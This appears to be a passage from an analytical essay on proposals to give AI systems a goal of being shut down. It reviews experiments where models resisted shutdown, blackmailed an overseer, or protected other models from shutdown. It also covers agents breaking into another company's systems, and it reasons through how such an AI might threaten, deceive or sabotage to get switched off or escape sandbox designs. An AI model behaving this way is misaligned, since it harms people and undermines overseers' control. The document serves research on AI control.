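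Leaving a conversation is a much smaller step than shutdown, since the model keeps talking to everyone else. These models could leave whenever they liked, so they had no reason to pressure anyone. Ensign and colleagues speculate that AI systems, like people, are more likely to act out in situations that go against their preferences. A shutdown-seeking AI behind a barrier would be in such a situation for as long as it ran. But the researchers did not test what models do when they want to leave and can't.

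The results also suggest caution about the exit test described earlier. Exit rates varied substantially with the method and with the wording of the offer, and the order of the options could affect a model's answer. If a developer offered an exit only once, in one wording, the AI's response might reflect the wording more than the AI's goal.

### The opposite tendency

Most experiments on shutdown involve models that keep going when they should stop. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarises Palisade Research's 2025 shutdown tests, in which some models trying to finish a task interfered with the mechanism meant to switch them off. In 2026, researchers at UC Berkeley and UC Santa Cruz found that models sometimes schemed to protect other models from shutdown without being asked.

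These results may be weaker evidence of a wish to survive than they seem. Thorstad suggests that the models in Palisade's original tests may have been following their instructions to solve problems, and would have accepted shutdown if someone had also asked them to honour shutdown requests. *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity* supports this reading. When the instructions made clear that shutdown took precedence over the task, Gemini 2.5 Pro complied every time, and OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini made no attempt to avoid shutdown. All three still complied when the instructions added that a newer model would replace them.

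Newer models also mostly comply. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026), in *ShutdownMod*, asked seven recent models to stop in the middle of programming work, and gave them a way to check that a request was genuine. Across three kinds of work, the models failed to comply with 0.8% to 3.6% of requests. Some carried on even after confirming that the request was genuine, and gave finishing or submitting their work as the reason. In a separate test with no way to check, some of the models that were best at obeying genuine requests also stopped for fake ones planted in the files they were reading.

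When present models don't follow instructions to stop, it is often because they prioritize their task. That would complicate giving one of them a shutdown goal through a prompt. Conitzer points out that a model trained or given higher-level instructions to "always complete all objectives given" might postpone its shutdown until it had done its secondary task as well as possible, even if that meant making major changes in the world. If such a model didn't pressure anyone to shut it down, an experimenter could not be sure whether the shutdown goal was harmless or the model had never adopted it.

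### What carries over to a shutdown goal

In Anthropic's fictional company, the AI, Alex, knew a damaging secret about Kyle, who decided whether it would be shut down. If Alex had wanted to be shut down rather than keep running, it could have sent Kyle almost the same email with a different demand. The models' skill in finding and using this leverage would therefore be just as useful to an AI that wanted to be shut down.

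Alex's incentives were also more like those of a shutdown-seeking AI than they appear. Alex was about to be replaced anyway, so unlike the staples AI, it had little to lose by making threats. A shutdown-seeking AI would have little to lose for as long as it was running.

Anthropic's blackmail rates don't apply directly to Goldstein and Robinson's AI, because Anthropic had closed off the honest options. It found that models generally preferred ethical ways to achieve their goals when they had any. Goldstein and Robinson's AI would have an honest option, since it could earn its shutdown by working. This is more reassuring the more achievable the work looks to the AI. The agents in AISI's exercise also had legitimate work to do, but a few tried to deceive people instead.

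Another difference is how the AI gets its goal. Anthropic wrote Alex's goal into a prompt, and the models kept the other habits and values they had learned in training. Those habits and values may explain why a direct order cut the blackmail rate by more than half. Goldstein and Robinson would give the AI its goal through training. If that worked, the AI might lack these restraints and put pressure on people more often than the tested models did.

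A direct test would not be hard to set up, because Anthropic has published the code for its experiments. Researchers could tell Alex that its goal is to be shut down, have Kyle decide to keep it running, and let Alex earn its shutdown by finishing a task. Running the same scenario without the shutdown goal would show how much of any pressure the goal had caused. Making the task harder across runs would show whether models turn to pressure as they become less likely to succeed honestly. The goal would still come from a prompt, and models that recognised the test might behave better than they would in real use.

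## Is this less dangerous than an AI that resists shutdown?

Defenders of shutdown-seeking AI can accept that it may pressure people and still argue that its failures are less dangerous than those of an AI that resists shutdown. An AI that resists shutdown might permanently escape human control, while one that seeks shutdown gets what it wants as soon as it is turned off and can do nothing more after that.

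### From "no significant harm" to a dilemma

Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft gives the simplest version of this reply, claiming that successful manipulation would do no significant harm because the AI would only shut down. This leaves out any harm the AI does to get itself shut down. The claim fits an AI that talks an overseer into pressing the button, but not one that poisons a reservoir to make the overseer press it.

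In the 2024 paper, Goldstein and Robinson replace this claim with the dilemma mentioned earlier, that such an AI may be either unsafe or useless. They add that any dangerous ability, such as hacking, raises the same dilemma, because designers may set the barrier so that the AI develops the ability too far or uses it too much.

They think this describes the engineering task and is no reason to give up on it. They now claim that a shutdown goal has the advantage of letting designers "fail in a safe way so that we may try again." They argue that manipulation would be a decisive objection only if a critic could show that nobody can build an effective environment for such an AI. They accept that this may be true for superintelligent systems, but doubt that a good argument for it would be easy to produce. They also suggest that vetted shutdown-seeking AIs could help design the environments of later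 ones.

This asks too much of critics. A safe environment might exist but take designers ten attempts to find, and the damage from the first nine would matter a great deal. Help from vetted AIs also has a weakness, because an AI that is rewarded with shutdown for designing a barrier wants its overseers to accept the design whether or not the barrier works.

### Why a shutdown-seeking AI looks safer

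In the model that Soares and colleagues built, the incentives to seek shutdown and to resist it are symmetric, and reversing the signs in the proof for one gives the proof for the other. But the symmetry is only in the incentives. An AI that seeks shutdown and one that resists it may do very different amounts of damage, and different things end that damage.

A shutdown-seeking AI's demand is usually easy to meet. Its overseers can already turn it off, though they would lose the work it had left to do. An AI that wants to keep running needs electricity, hardware and people's tolerance for as long as its goal lasts, and it may never have enough of them.

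Goldstein and Robinson give the example of an AI that wants at least a thousand paperclips to exist. They assume it maximises its expected score and never gives a possible event a probability of zero. After making a million paperclips, it might be 99.999% sure it has succeeded, but the remaining 0.001% gives it a reason to make more and keep checking. It will go on using resources until it competes with people for them. Goldstein and Robinson call this entrenchment. A shutdown-seeking AI would have to do any entrenching before it first succeeded in shutting down.

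Shutting the AI down, as it demands, also ends most of the harm. *Quantifying stability of non-power-seeking in artificial agents* argues that an AI that sought power without resisting shutdown would probably do limited damage, because people would shut it down as soon as they noticed. An AI that feared shutdown might hide its intentions while it gained power, but this one would not.

In *The Law of Stop*, the legal scholar Perez (2026) describes how AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Hugging Face stopped the intrusion without knowing where it came from, and OpenAI traced it to its own agents four days later. An agent that had carried out the attack to get itself shut down would have wanted OpenAI to know immediately.

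### Harm on the way to the button

The argument about limited damage works for an AI that doesn't mind being shut down, but it is weaker for one that wants to be shut down. Such an AI may misbehave so that people will notice, and may make things worse until somebody acts. The total harm then depends on how quickly people respond. If the damage is $1 million on the first day and doubles every day, stopping the AI after four days limits the total to $15 million. After ten days, the total is just over $1 billion.

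People often don't stop an AI system that causes harm. Perez had two language models classify about 1,400 incidents of harm involving AI. In roughly 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept for analysis, nobody stopped the system. But these incidents include deepfakes and biased risk scores, which are easier to ignore than a direct threat, and people more often stopped systems that had more autonomy. A shutdown-seeking AI would also try to attract attention. Still, if its overseers were slow or had no practical way to stop it, it would have a reason to do more harm.

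Stopping a system can also be dangerous. Perez gives the example of process plants, where operators have to shut equipment down in a set order because an abrupt stop can cause the release of material that it was meant to prevent. If an AI ran such a plant and threatened to damage it, its overseers might need hours to shut the AI down safely, and the AI would have no reason of its own to wait.

A measure that restrains an AI that resists shutdown can encourage misbehaviour in an AI that seeks it, because shutdown is the second AI's reward. A fast off-switch and overseers who readily use it give an AI that wants to stay on a reason to behave, but they also let an AI that wants to stop get its way sooner by making threats. A company that didn't know which goal its training had produced would struggle to find a shutdown policy that discouraged both kinds of misbehaviour.

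### What the AI might leave running

Conitzer worries that a capable AI might delay its shutdown while it made major changes in the world to ensure that it would succeed in shutting down. It might also release other powerful AI systems to check that it had really shut down, and those systems would still be running afterwards.

An AI that wants to be shut down could also leave other systems running because it built them to help with its task. Goldstein and Robinson imagine an AI that can earn its shutdown by producing enough paperclips, and that builds specialised AIs to help. These helpers could be dangerous if they didn't want to be shut down themselves. Goldstein and Robinson don't consider this a serious problem, because an AI that builds another AI faces the same risks as human designers do. It would worry about its helpers learning the wrong goal, so it might give them a shutdown goal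 too.

A commenter on Goldstein and Robinson's draft was less confident. Suppose overseers promise to shut an AI down once it has written a useful research assistant. The AI's easiest way to make the assistant behave might be to keep it under control, even if the assistant wants to escape. Once the overseers have checked that the assistant works and shut down the AI, the assistant is free to pursue its own goal. This objection seems right for an AI that cares only about being shut down, since it doesn't care what the assistant does afterwards.

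### When people depend on the AI

Shutdown could be a disaster if people had come to rely on the AI. Conitzer imagines a very powerful AI that fails to get past its barrier and helps people with many things, until they depend on it, perhaps even for their survival. Then it works out how to shut itself down.

People could return to an older, less capable AI, as long as losing the new one didn't cause damage too soon. But if the new AI escaped because of a change in the world, such as a widely publicised discovery, the older one might be able to use the same discovery. Conitzer therefore suggests building barriers out of puzzles that an AI either solves straight away or never solves, so that a barrier that holds at first will probably keep holding.

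That doesn't help if the AI tries to make its overseers shut it down, because people and their circumstances change. An AI that has no way to pressure anyone on the staff this year might learn an employee's embarrassing secret next year, or find a new employee easier to frighten.

A milder interruption began in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from two of its most capable models. According to Perez, the company could not sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. One of them had been available to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure providers. Anthropic restored access in stages, finishing on 1 July, 19 days after the order. It maintained that other public models had comparable abilities, so many users presumably had alternatives, which they might not have in Conitzer's scenario.

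People can also come to depend on an AI that resists shutdown, which would make them reluctant to switch it off even while they still could. But that AI would not want to stop working and leave them without it.

### Restarts

Designers can "try again" safely only if they respond sensibly to each shutdown. Conitzer's informal theorem assumes that they immediately stop building stronger AIs, and Perez points out that no engineer can guarantee this. After a shutdown, a developer has a product that no longer works and perhaps competitors whose products still do. The obvious fix is to put a stronger barrier between the AI and shutdown.

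Conitzer fears an arms race in which developers keep strengthening their barriers so that the AI will do its job, even when its abilities should worry them. They might fix each weakness before restarting it, but he still thinks something would likely go wrong eventually, perhaps because it developed a dangerous ability nobody had anticipated.

Each repair to the barrier also makes pressuring its overseers relatively more attractive to the AI, because the work is still as hard and the overseers are still as easy to deceive. A strong enough barrier removes the AI's only harmless shortcut to shutdown.

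Soares and colleagues object to this kind of repair in general. They compare it to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a cooling element to compete with the heating coil. They think it unwise to build a system that wants to resist its creators but can't, because a very capable AI might get around restraints that look solid to people.

Anthropic's response to the June order shows that a restart can be more careful. Before restoring general access, the company trained a classifier, a program that screens requests, to block a known method of bypassing its safeguards. Perez notes that the reopening was gradual and conditional on evidence, and that current rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect how to restart it. Conitzer's worry, however, is about weaknesses that nobody has found.

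An AI that expects to be restarted might not be satisfied with being shut down. How much it minds being turned on again depends on its exact goal and how patient it is. Suppose an AI scores one point for each day it is off, with later days discounted by a fixed daily factor.

| Daily factor | Value of permanent shutdown | Value of 19 days off | Value of a 5% chance of permanent shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
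| 0.999 | 1,000 | 18.8 | 50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 8.6 | 0.5 |

If we ignore what either AI could achieve after a restart, the patient AI would give up a guaranteed 19 days off for a 5% chance of staying off forever, so it has a reason to consider the extreme plans described earlier for preventing a restart. The impatient AI gets most of what it wants from the 19 days.

Training could also go wrong by producing an AI that wants to shut down as many times as possible. Goldstein and Robinson think such an AI would be especially likely to entrench itself. It would want people to restart it, and might try to seize both the on-switch and the off-switch so that it could repeat the process forever. It would need hardware, power and protection from interference, much as an AI that resists shutdown would. The lingering AI in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* is another case where a shutdown goal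 produces the failure it was meant to prevent.

### Comparing the two failures

| | AI that resists shutdown | AI that seeks shutdown |
|---|---|---|
| What it wants | To keep running so that it can pursue another goal | To go off, and perhaps to stay off |
| What ends the episode | People regain control, or can no longer threaten the AI | Overseers press the button, or the AI reaches it |
| How far harm can go | Permanent loss of human control | Usually as far as it takes to get the button pressed, but possibly a catastrophe if the AI wants to prevent a restart |
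| What remains afterwards | If it wins, a running AI that can defend itself | An AI that is off, the damage already done, and any systems it left running |

Resisting shutdown typically does more harm, because the AI can keep causing harm for as long as it runs. But the comparison also depends on how often each failure happens. Suppose resistance does $10 billion of damage on average, and pressuring people to shut the AI down does $50 million. If 40% of shutdown-seeking AIs use pressure, the expected damage from each one is $20 million. An ordinary AI has a higher expected damage only if its chance of resisting is above 0.2%.

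If one case of pressure in 200 were a catastrophe that did $10 billion of damage, the expected damage from each shutdown-seeking AI would roughly double to $40 million. Adding the shutdown goal would then improve safety only if the chance of resistance were above 0.4%. These figures are invented, and the reply depends on the real ones, which nobody knows.

### How likely is resistance?

Thorstad argues in *Revisiting the shutdown problem* that the case for expecting catastrophic resistance is weaker than many researchers assume. He asks whether it is hard to build a competent AI that will shut down on request when continuing to run would lead to an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction. This question is narrower than whether an AI might sometimes ignore an instruction to stop.

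One of Thorstad's arguments is that a request can change what an agent prefers. When his dog picks up something disgusting on a walk, it would rather eat it, but it drops it when told to. An AI might likewise prefer to keep running until people urgently ask it to stop, and then prefer to stop. The request is evidence that something may be badly wrong, and an AI that cares about people's wishes also has a reason to respect the request. Thorstad says Thornley's theorem about agents that manipulate their shutdown buttons describes the AI's preferences before anyone has made a request.

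Thorstad also criticises a theorem by the AI researchers Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that training fixes an AI's behaviour only in the situations it has met, and that the AI is equally likely to learn any goal that fits those situations. For each goal that favours shutdown in a new situation, there are many equally likely goals that favour staying on, so the AI will probably avoid shutdown. Thorstad replies that modern AI systems learn general lessons, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is unlikely to steal an albino one, even if it has never met that case.

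The experimental evidence doesn't persuade Thorstad either. In Palisade's tests, 13 models worked through maths problems and learned partway that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown cut the rate to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. An instruction giving shutdown priority over everything else cut Grok 4's rate to 2%. Thorstad points out that this was a single task with no serious harm at stake, and that most of the remaining resistance came from one model.

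Perez, however, concludes from the same experiment that instructions alone can't guarantee a stop, because models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, the standing instructions that are supposed to outrank a user's. But he also cites a test of realistic, harmless scenarios in which resistance to shutdown was among the least common reasons for misbehaviour, at about 16%.

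Thorstad shows that the existing arguments leave gaps. He doesn't show that resistance is unlikely, and he gives no probability for the comparison above. But his argument still weakens the reply, because an AI without a shutdown goal might never resist shutdown in a dangerous way. Designers who add the goal give the AI a known incentive to pressure people, and they do so to prevent a failure whose probability is unknown.

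His reasons for optimism also don't help much with a shutdown-seeking AI. They depend on the AI having other goals, such as respect for people, and an AI that only wants to be shut down has none. If its overseers beg it to stop making threats, it learns that the threats are working.

If training carries over to new situations as well as Thorstad suggests, designers may be able to teach an AI to respect people and stop on request, which would reduce the need for the failsafe. If it carries over badly, the shutdown goal may not survive outside training either. The proposal is most useful between these extremes, where training can reliably instil a simple goal but not a complicated one, and Goldstein and Robinson are in effect relying on that being the case.

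### The safety tax

Goldstein and Robinson also describe manipulation as a "safety tax," meaning usefulness that people give up in exchange for safety. Having no AI at all would be the safest choice and the highest possible tax. When a shutdown-seeking AI gets itself switched off early, its owners lose the work it would have done. Some firms may respond by building AIs without the goal of being shut down, and Goldstein and Robinson warn that even a few such AIs could create serious risks.

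Suppose each AI in the earlier example could do $10 million of work, but the 40% that use pressure get shut down before doing any of it. The tax averages $4 million per AI. If an ordinary AI has a 0.3% chance of resisting, its expected damage is $30 million, compared with $20 million for the shutdown-seeking one. Society should pay $4 million to avoid $10 million of damage. But a firm that bears only a tenth of the damage would save $1 million, so it would build the ordinary AI.

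Other solutions to the shutdown problem also have drawbacks. Thorstad examines agents that researchers train to be neutral about how long they run, so that they have no reason to resist or seek shutdown. In a simple game where a short run offers 1 coin and a long run offers 100, such an agent chooses between them at random and collects 50.5 coins on average, while an ordinary agent collects 100. Thorstad thinks researchers should establish how likely dangerous resistance to shutdown is before they accept drawbacks like this, and the same advice applies to giving an AI the goal of being shut down.

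To avoid the tax, Goldstein and Robinson suggest using shutdown-seeking AIs in development but not in deployment. Developers would first build these AIs and test their methods on them, assuming they are unlikely to harm anyone. Once the methods had proved safe, developers would use them to build and release AIs with other goals, such as making paperclips. The released AIs would not want to make their users turn them off. Developers would also get many chances to correct mistakes before releasing anything.

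The main drawback, as Goldstein and Robinson acknowledge, is that the released AIs no longer have the tripwire. These AIs may also resist shutdown, the failure that the shutdown goal was supposed to replace with a milder one. Success in the first stage may reveal little about that risk, because developers working with an AI that wants to stop get few chances to test whether their methods can control one that wants to continue.

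The second stage also requires new AIs, or old ones whose goal developers have managed to change. Goldstein and Robinson concede that a shutdown-seeking AI may resist losing its goal, because it would then be less likely to shut down. A developer who tried to retrain one for release could therefore give it a new reason to pressure people, just when it was about to gain access to more of them.

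## Can designers make pressure a losing strategy?

A shutdown-seeking AI will pressure people when that looks like a better route to shutdown than doing its work. Designers can leave its goal alone and change the incentives for each route. Or they can build an AI that gains nothing when someone presses the shutdown button. This removes the motive for pressure, but it usually removes the failsafe too.

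### Putting the routes in order

The simplest design, from a half-joking post by Slime Mold Time Mold, makes completing the task the easiest route to shutdown, self-exit harder, and harming people the hardest. Goldstein and Robinson ask for the first part of this ordering, with obedience as the easiest path and any other path requiring a large leap in ability. Deception should also be harder than self-exit, because an AI that learns to fool its overseers before it can use the self-exit will probably fool them.

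A threatening message takes little time or skill to write. Designers can't do much to change that, but they can make threats less likely to work. Requiring two people to agree before anyone shuts the AI down would make frightening one of them less useful, but it would also slow the response to a real danger.

Designers can also make the task quicker. In the 200-day example, the impatient AI, with a daily factor of 0.99, turned to pressure if pressure had more than about a 12% chance of working. If the job takes only 10 days and nothing else changes, that threshold rises to about 95%. Developers could therefore split a long project into ten-day pieces, give each to a fresh copy of the AI, and switch each copy off when it finishes. The overseers would have 20 results to check, and each copy would still have a reason to hand in work that only looked finished. Some projects can't be split this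 way, and the plan fails if the AI minds that other copies are running.

Some tasks don't fit this ordering, in which the exit has to be harder than the task but easier than anything dangerous the AI could do. An AI that looks for security holes in a bank's network needs to be good at hacking to earn its shutdown, and it might use the same skill to open the safe on its first day. A stronger safe would prevent that but would also weaken the tripwire.

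The ordering might also encourage the AI to develop dangerous abilities, since these are its other means of getting shut down. Goldstein and Robinson doubt that this makes it worse than other AIs, because such abilities are useful for almost any goal. They add that a shutdown-seeking AI would use them only to shut down. That is less reassuring if the ability is manipulation, because the AI would be manipulating people to get itself shut down.

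### A sandbox inside a sandbox

Conitzer proposes a more detailed arrangement, with one sandbox inside another. A sandbox is a closed computing environment that keeps a program from affecting anything outside it. The AI starts in the inner sandbox, which is just strong enough that designers would worry if the AI broke out. A simple, fast and reliable off-button is outside the inner sandbox but inside the outer one, which is as strong as the designers can make it. A narrow channel, perhaps only text messages, connects the AI to the people it works for.

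The channel creates the opening for pressure, so Conitzer wants any ability to manipulate people to open an easy exit from the inner sandbox as well. He suggests two kinds:

- **Puzzles about other minds.** The AI gets out by working out what other people believe or intend. Solving the puzzles should be easier than manipulating the people at the other end of the channel.
- **A public web page.** A single visit to the page releases the AI from the inner sandbox or shuts it down at once. An AI that could talk people into something dangerous could presumably talk someone into opening a web page.

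The web page is appealing because manipulating someone into opening it would do almost no harm. But if the staff know what the page does, they may refuse to open it, and the AI could find it easier to frighten them into pressing the real button. If they don't know, someone might open it by accident. A competitor who learned the address could also use it to switch the AI off.

The puzzles about other minds may test the wrong ability. The AI models that Hackenburg and colleagues tested seemed to persuade people through the amount of information they gave, so an AI might fail a difficult puzzle and still wear down an overseer.

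Conitzer's informal theorem, introduced earlier, gives the conditions needed for the sandboxes to work. He describes an AI by a list of scores, one for each ability. For every dangerous list *c*, there must be a list *a* that is lower on every score but still good enough for an AI to escape its sandbox. Developers must then test an AI whose list *b* lies between the two. Manipulation makes each of his four assumptions somewhat less likely to hold.

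| Assumption | How manipulation could break it |
|---|---|
| (a) Scores of *a* or higher are enough to leave the inner sandbox | The AI learns to influence people before it can open any exit |
| (b) Developers finish testing an AI with scores *b* before trying a stronger one | Persuasive ability jumps from below *a* to *c* between one model and the next |
| (c) That AI leaves at once and presses the button | Getting an overseer to press the button is quicker |
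| (d) The developers then stop building stronger AIs | Earlier false alarms have taught them to carry on |

Assumption (a) is hardest to satisfy for manipulation, because *a* has to be lower than *c* on every score. Suppose, with invented scores out of 10, that a dangerous manipulator has 2 for code-breaking and 8 for influencing people. If the only exit is a safe that needs 5 for code-breaking, no AI with lower scores than the manipulator can open it, and the assumption fails. The assumption would hold if designers added an exit that needs only 6 for influencing people. An AI with scores of 1 and 6 could then leave, and developers who tested one with 1.5 and 7 would get their warning.

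Each dangerous ability needs its own exit, and the exit for manipulation is the hardest to set. Designers can choose how hard a code is to break, but how easily the AI can influence a person depends on who is on duty, what the AI knows about them and how tired they are.

Conitzer also asks whether one could prove the more modest claim that adding the shutdown goal to other safety methods never makes an AI less safe. Even an incomplete set of exits might help, if the AI happened to reach one of them before it developed an ability that the designers had missed. But pressure is an obstacle to any such proof, because an AI with a harmless task has no reason to frighten people into turning it off until it is given the shutdown goal.

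Designers could close the channel altogether and read the AI's work only after shutting it down. In a footnote, Conitzer warns that an AI might write its work so as to trick people into restarting it. An AI that wants to stay off wouldn't do that, but it would have no reason to work for shutdown if shutdown came on a fixed day regardless. Designers could instead have a program check the work and trigger the shutdown, but the AI would then have a reason to fool the program. That risk might be acceptable for work that a program can check reliably, such as some mathematical proofs, because fooling a program is less harmful than threatening a person.

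### A worse shutdown for misbehaviour

Designers could also let pressure succeed but make the result worth less to the AI. In their published paper, Goldstein and Robinson suggest a "slow shutdown", in which overseers cut a misbehaving AI's computing power until the AI is almost off. The AI then has too little computing power to manipulate anyone or speed up its shutdown. An AI that expected this might decide it would do better to work.

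Overseers can commit to a slow shutdown more easily than to refusing to act, because a slow shutdown also stops the AI from doing further harm. But they have to set the level of computing power carefully, because if designers define shutdown by a threshold, a slow shutdown below that threshold would give the AI what it wanted.

In the 200-day example, honest work was worth 0.134 to the impatient AI and pressure was worth 0.298. About 0.285 of the value of pressure came from the 30% chance of a shutdown on day 5, and the rest came from the later shutdown that followed a failed attempt. If a shutdown obtained through pressure is worth only a fraction *s* of a normal one, pressure is worth 0.285 × *s* + 0.013, which is less than honest work is worth when *s* is below about 0.43.

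A slow shutdown that took about 85 days to turn the AI fully off would reduce the value by that much. A smaller penalty is enough for the patient AI, which has a daily factor of 0.999. Its best form of pressure, a 150-day plan, was only slightly better than work, so a slow shutdown of about 30 days would make the plan worse than work. The slow shutdown has to be longer if the pressure is more likely to succeed. If the impatient AI's attempt on day 5 had a 95% chance of success, *s* would have to fall below about 0.15, which means a slow shutdown of about 190 days.

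These figures assume that the overseers always recognise pressure when it works. If they miss it, the AI gets a normal shutdown. The next table returns to the impatient AI with a 30% chance of success and shows how often its overseers must recognise successful pressure to make work the better option.

| Value of the punished shutdown (a normal one is 1) | Share of successful pressure that overseers must recognise |
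|---|---|
| 0.4 | more than 96% |
| 0.2 | more than 72% |
| 0 | more than 57% |
| −1 | more than 29% |

Overseers would recognise nearly all open threats made to them but very few successful lies, so the penalty would push the AI from threats towards lies. That would be better for anyone the AI might have hurt, but it would make the AI's alarms less trustworthy. The penalty could also discourage an AI from reporting a real fault in itself, because it would risk a slow shutdown if overseers thought it was pretending.

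The last row of the table, where the AI would rather stay on than receive the punishment, matches an idea in a footnote to Goldstein and Robinson's 2023 draft. They proposed a "happy shutdown" and a "sad shutdown", each with its own button. The AI would seek the first and avoid the second, and overseers could threaten a manipulative AI with the sad one. The footnote is missing from the published paper, which offers the slow shutdown instead.

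A sad shutdown works even if overseers miss most of the pressure, but it brings back the original shutdown problem. The AI has a reason to stop people from pressing the sad button, which they would want to press just when the AI had become dangerous. A slow shutdown has a weaker version of this defect, because an AI that expected one could arrange beforehand for some harm to continue until it was fully off.

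### Indifference to the button

Penalties leave the AI wanting to be shut down. Another footnote in Goldstein and Robinson's draft describes a halfway design with the goal "shut down if you can". They interpret this goal as one the AI can meet either by lacking a dangerous ability, such as the ability to manipulate people, or by shutting down. An AI without the ability has already met the goal, so it has no reason to pressure anyone or to acquire the ability. It also has no reason to do a task in order to be shut down, so it would need the task as a separate goal. If it later became able to manipulate people, it would start wanting to shut down just as it gained the means to pressure them. Goldstein and Robinson note that a reward with this conditional structure is hard to design.

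Utility indifference goes further and tries to make the agent indifferent to whether anyone presses the button. It adds a correction term, *f*, to the two-part model described earlier. In the version that Soares and colleagues examine, the agent's score is:

- the normal score, if nobody presses the button
- the shutdown score + *f*, if somebody does

where

*f* = expected normal score if nobody presses − expected shutdown score if somebody does.

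The agent calculates a separate *f* for each action available to it before it learns whether anyone has pressed the button. The first part of *f* compensates the agent for the work it would miss, and the second part cancels any gain from shutting down.

In the invented example used earlier, the agent's normal score is 10. Manipulation lowers that score by 2 and raises the chance that someone presses the shutdown button from 0.1 to 0.6. If shutdown scores 15, the correction makes the agent behave normally instead of manipulating people.

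| Action | Expected score without correction | *f* | Expected score with correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Behaving normally | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 15 = 10.5 | 10 − 15 = −5 | 10 |
| Manipulating | 0.4 × 8 + 0.6 × 15 = 12.2 | 8 − 15 = −7 | 8 |

Once somebody has pressed the button, *f* is fixed, so shutting down is still the agent's best option. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent will not give up any of its expected normal score just to change the chance of a press. Goldstein and Robinson regard the lack of manipulation as the main advantage of indifference over their own proposal, but they object that training an AI to balance two goals exactly would be much harder than rewarding it for shutting down.

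### Managing the news

The correction has a side effect that can make pressure useful to the agent again. The agent judges each action by how well things would go if nobody pressed the button, and it can improve that estimate by making sure somebody presses it whenever things go badly. Soares and colleagues call this "managing the news".

In one example, an agent scores 10 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it only watches, its expected score is 5. But it could build an arm that presses its shutdown button if the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only if the coin landed heads, so the expected score without a press would be 10. The correction raises the expected score with a press to match, so the agent expects 10 either way. It therefore builds the arm, even though doing so doesn't change the coin's odds.

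An agent that can't reach its button could get the same result through people. Soares and colleagues warn that it might commit in advance to destructive acts whenever things go badly, so that its programmers shut it down. Suppose an AI is running a drug trial with a 20% chance of success, and scores 10 for success and 0 for failure. Its expected score is 2. If it arranges to wreck the laboratory's freezers whenever the trial fails, and its overseers always respond by shutting it down, its expected score rises to 10. If they respond only half the time, it is still about 3.3, because a third of the trials that end without a shutdown are successes. These figures assume that the sabotage itself doesn't lower the AI's score. The AI therefore has a reason to create an emergency even though it doesn't value shutdown for its own sake.

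Soares and colleagues thought a different kind of reasoning might fix this. Carey and Everitt (2023) discuss one version, causal indifference, in *Human Control*. The agent imagines one case in which somebody presses the button and one in which nobody does, and treats both as fixed from outside, so nothing it does can affect which case it is in. If it imagines the button unpressed in this way, the coin still lands tails half the time and the arm doesn't help.

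Causal indifference also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown. Under the original correction, an agent that writes software for heavy machinery won't accept even the slightest inconvenience to make sure the machines stop when it is shut down. A causally indifferent agent plans for the case where somebody presses the shutdown button, so it avoids building helpers that won't stop.

### What indifference leaves unsolved

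Carey and Everitt define three properties that keep an AI under human control:

- **Obedience:** the AI and any helpers it has created shut down whenever the person asks.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they know, they should expect to do worse by letting the AI continue.
- **Caution:** shutting the AI down would not leave the person below a neutral level of wellbeing on average. This rules out an AI that makes itself indispensable.

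"Human Control: Definitions and Algorithms" calls an AI "shutdown instructable" if it is obedient and cautious and keeps the person vigilant, and proves that such an AI does the person no harm on average.

Utility indifference guarantees a weaker version of this, and only under strong assumptions. The main assumption is that an indifferent AI will leave people vigilant. In a counterexample from Carey and Everitt, a person is equally likely to want the AI to stop or to continue, and the AI can take an action that raises its own score but may keep the person from asking it to stop. The AI takes that action for the extra score, though it has no incentive to influence whether the person does so. The person ends up worse off on average than if the AI had shut down. A causally indifferent AI makes the same choice.

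These definitions were designed mainly for AIs that avoid shutdown, and they don't rule out all pressure from one that seeks it. A person can count as vigilant even if they ask for shutdown more often than necessary. An AI could therefore use a false fault report to frighten its overseer into switching it off, and still count as obedient and cautious, with a vigilant overseer. An AI that did serious harm to get shut down would not count as cautious unless it had also done enough good to compensate. Excluding feigned danger would require a further condition that the AI must not lead people to ask for shutdown when they would have let it continue had they known the truth.

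Carey and Everitt also suggest making the three properties strict constraints on what the AI may do. But two of them depend on what is good for the person, and if designers could fully specify that, they could build an AI to pursue it directly.

### Neutrality about when shutdown comes

Thornley's POST-Agents Proposal (2025) removes the motive in a different way. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible life of the agent. A POST-agent that likes paperclips prefers a five-day life with many paperclips to a five-day life with few. But it has no preference between a five-day life and a 200-day life, however many paperclips either contains. In practice, it chooses between them at random.

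Thornley's theorem about agents that discover facts doesn't apply to POST-agents, because it assumes that the agent can rank any two lives. A POST-agent doesn't rank lives of different lengths, and improving one of them doesn't change that.

With some further conditions, such an agent maximises its expected score while ignoring how likely each length of life is. It acts as though it were certain that it couldn't affect its chance of being shut down at any moment. Suppose such an AI writes reports, and its overseers will shut it down on either day 5 or day 200. If it works honestly, it will write 5 reports in the short life or 200 in the long one. Threatening its overseers takes time, so it would write only 4 or 190, but the chance of the short life would rise from 10% to 90%. The AI ignores that change in probability and works honestly, because it would then write more reports whichever day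 it is shut down.

The comparison depends on the AI being uncertain about when it will be shut down. If it were sure that a threat meant shutdown on day 5 and that work meant shutdown on day 200, it would have no preference between them and might make the threat at random. As long as each option could lead to shutdown on either day, it can compare lives of the same length. That uncertainty seems a reasonable assumption, since real overseers' reactions are hard to predict exactly.

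Another worry is that the agent might not stay neutral. An agent with gaps in its preferences could accept a series of trades that left it worse off, so it might fill in the gaps to protect itself. Thornley replies that it could instead protect itself by making a plan and sticking to it.

Developers train such an agent by giving it less reward for repeatedly choosing lives of the same length, and by keeping it from observing or remembering its earlier choices. Because it can't deliberately alternate between lengths, it learns to choose at random. This worked well when Thornley and his co-authors tested it on reinforcement-learning agents. But those agents were far simpler than an AI that could write a convincing threat, so the result is only weak evidence about whether such an AI would stay neutral.

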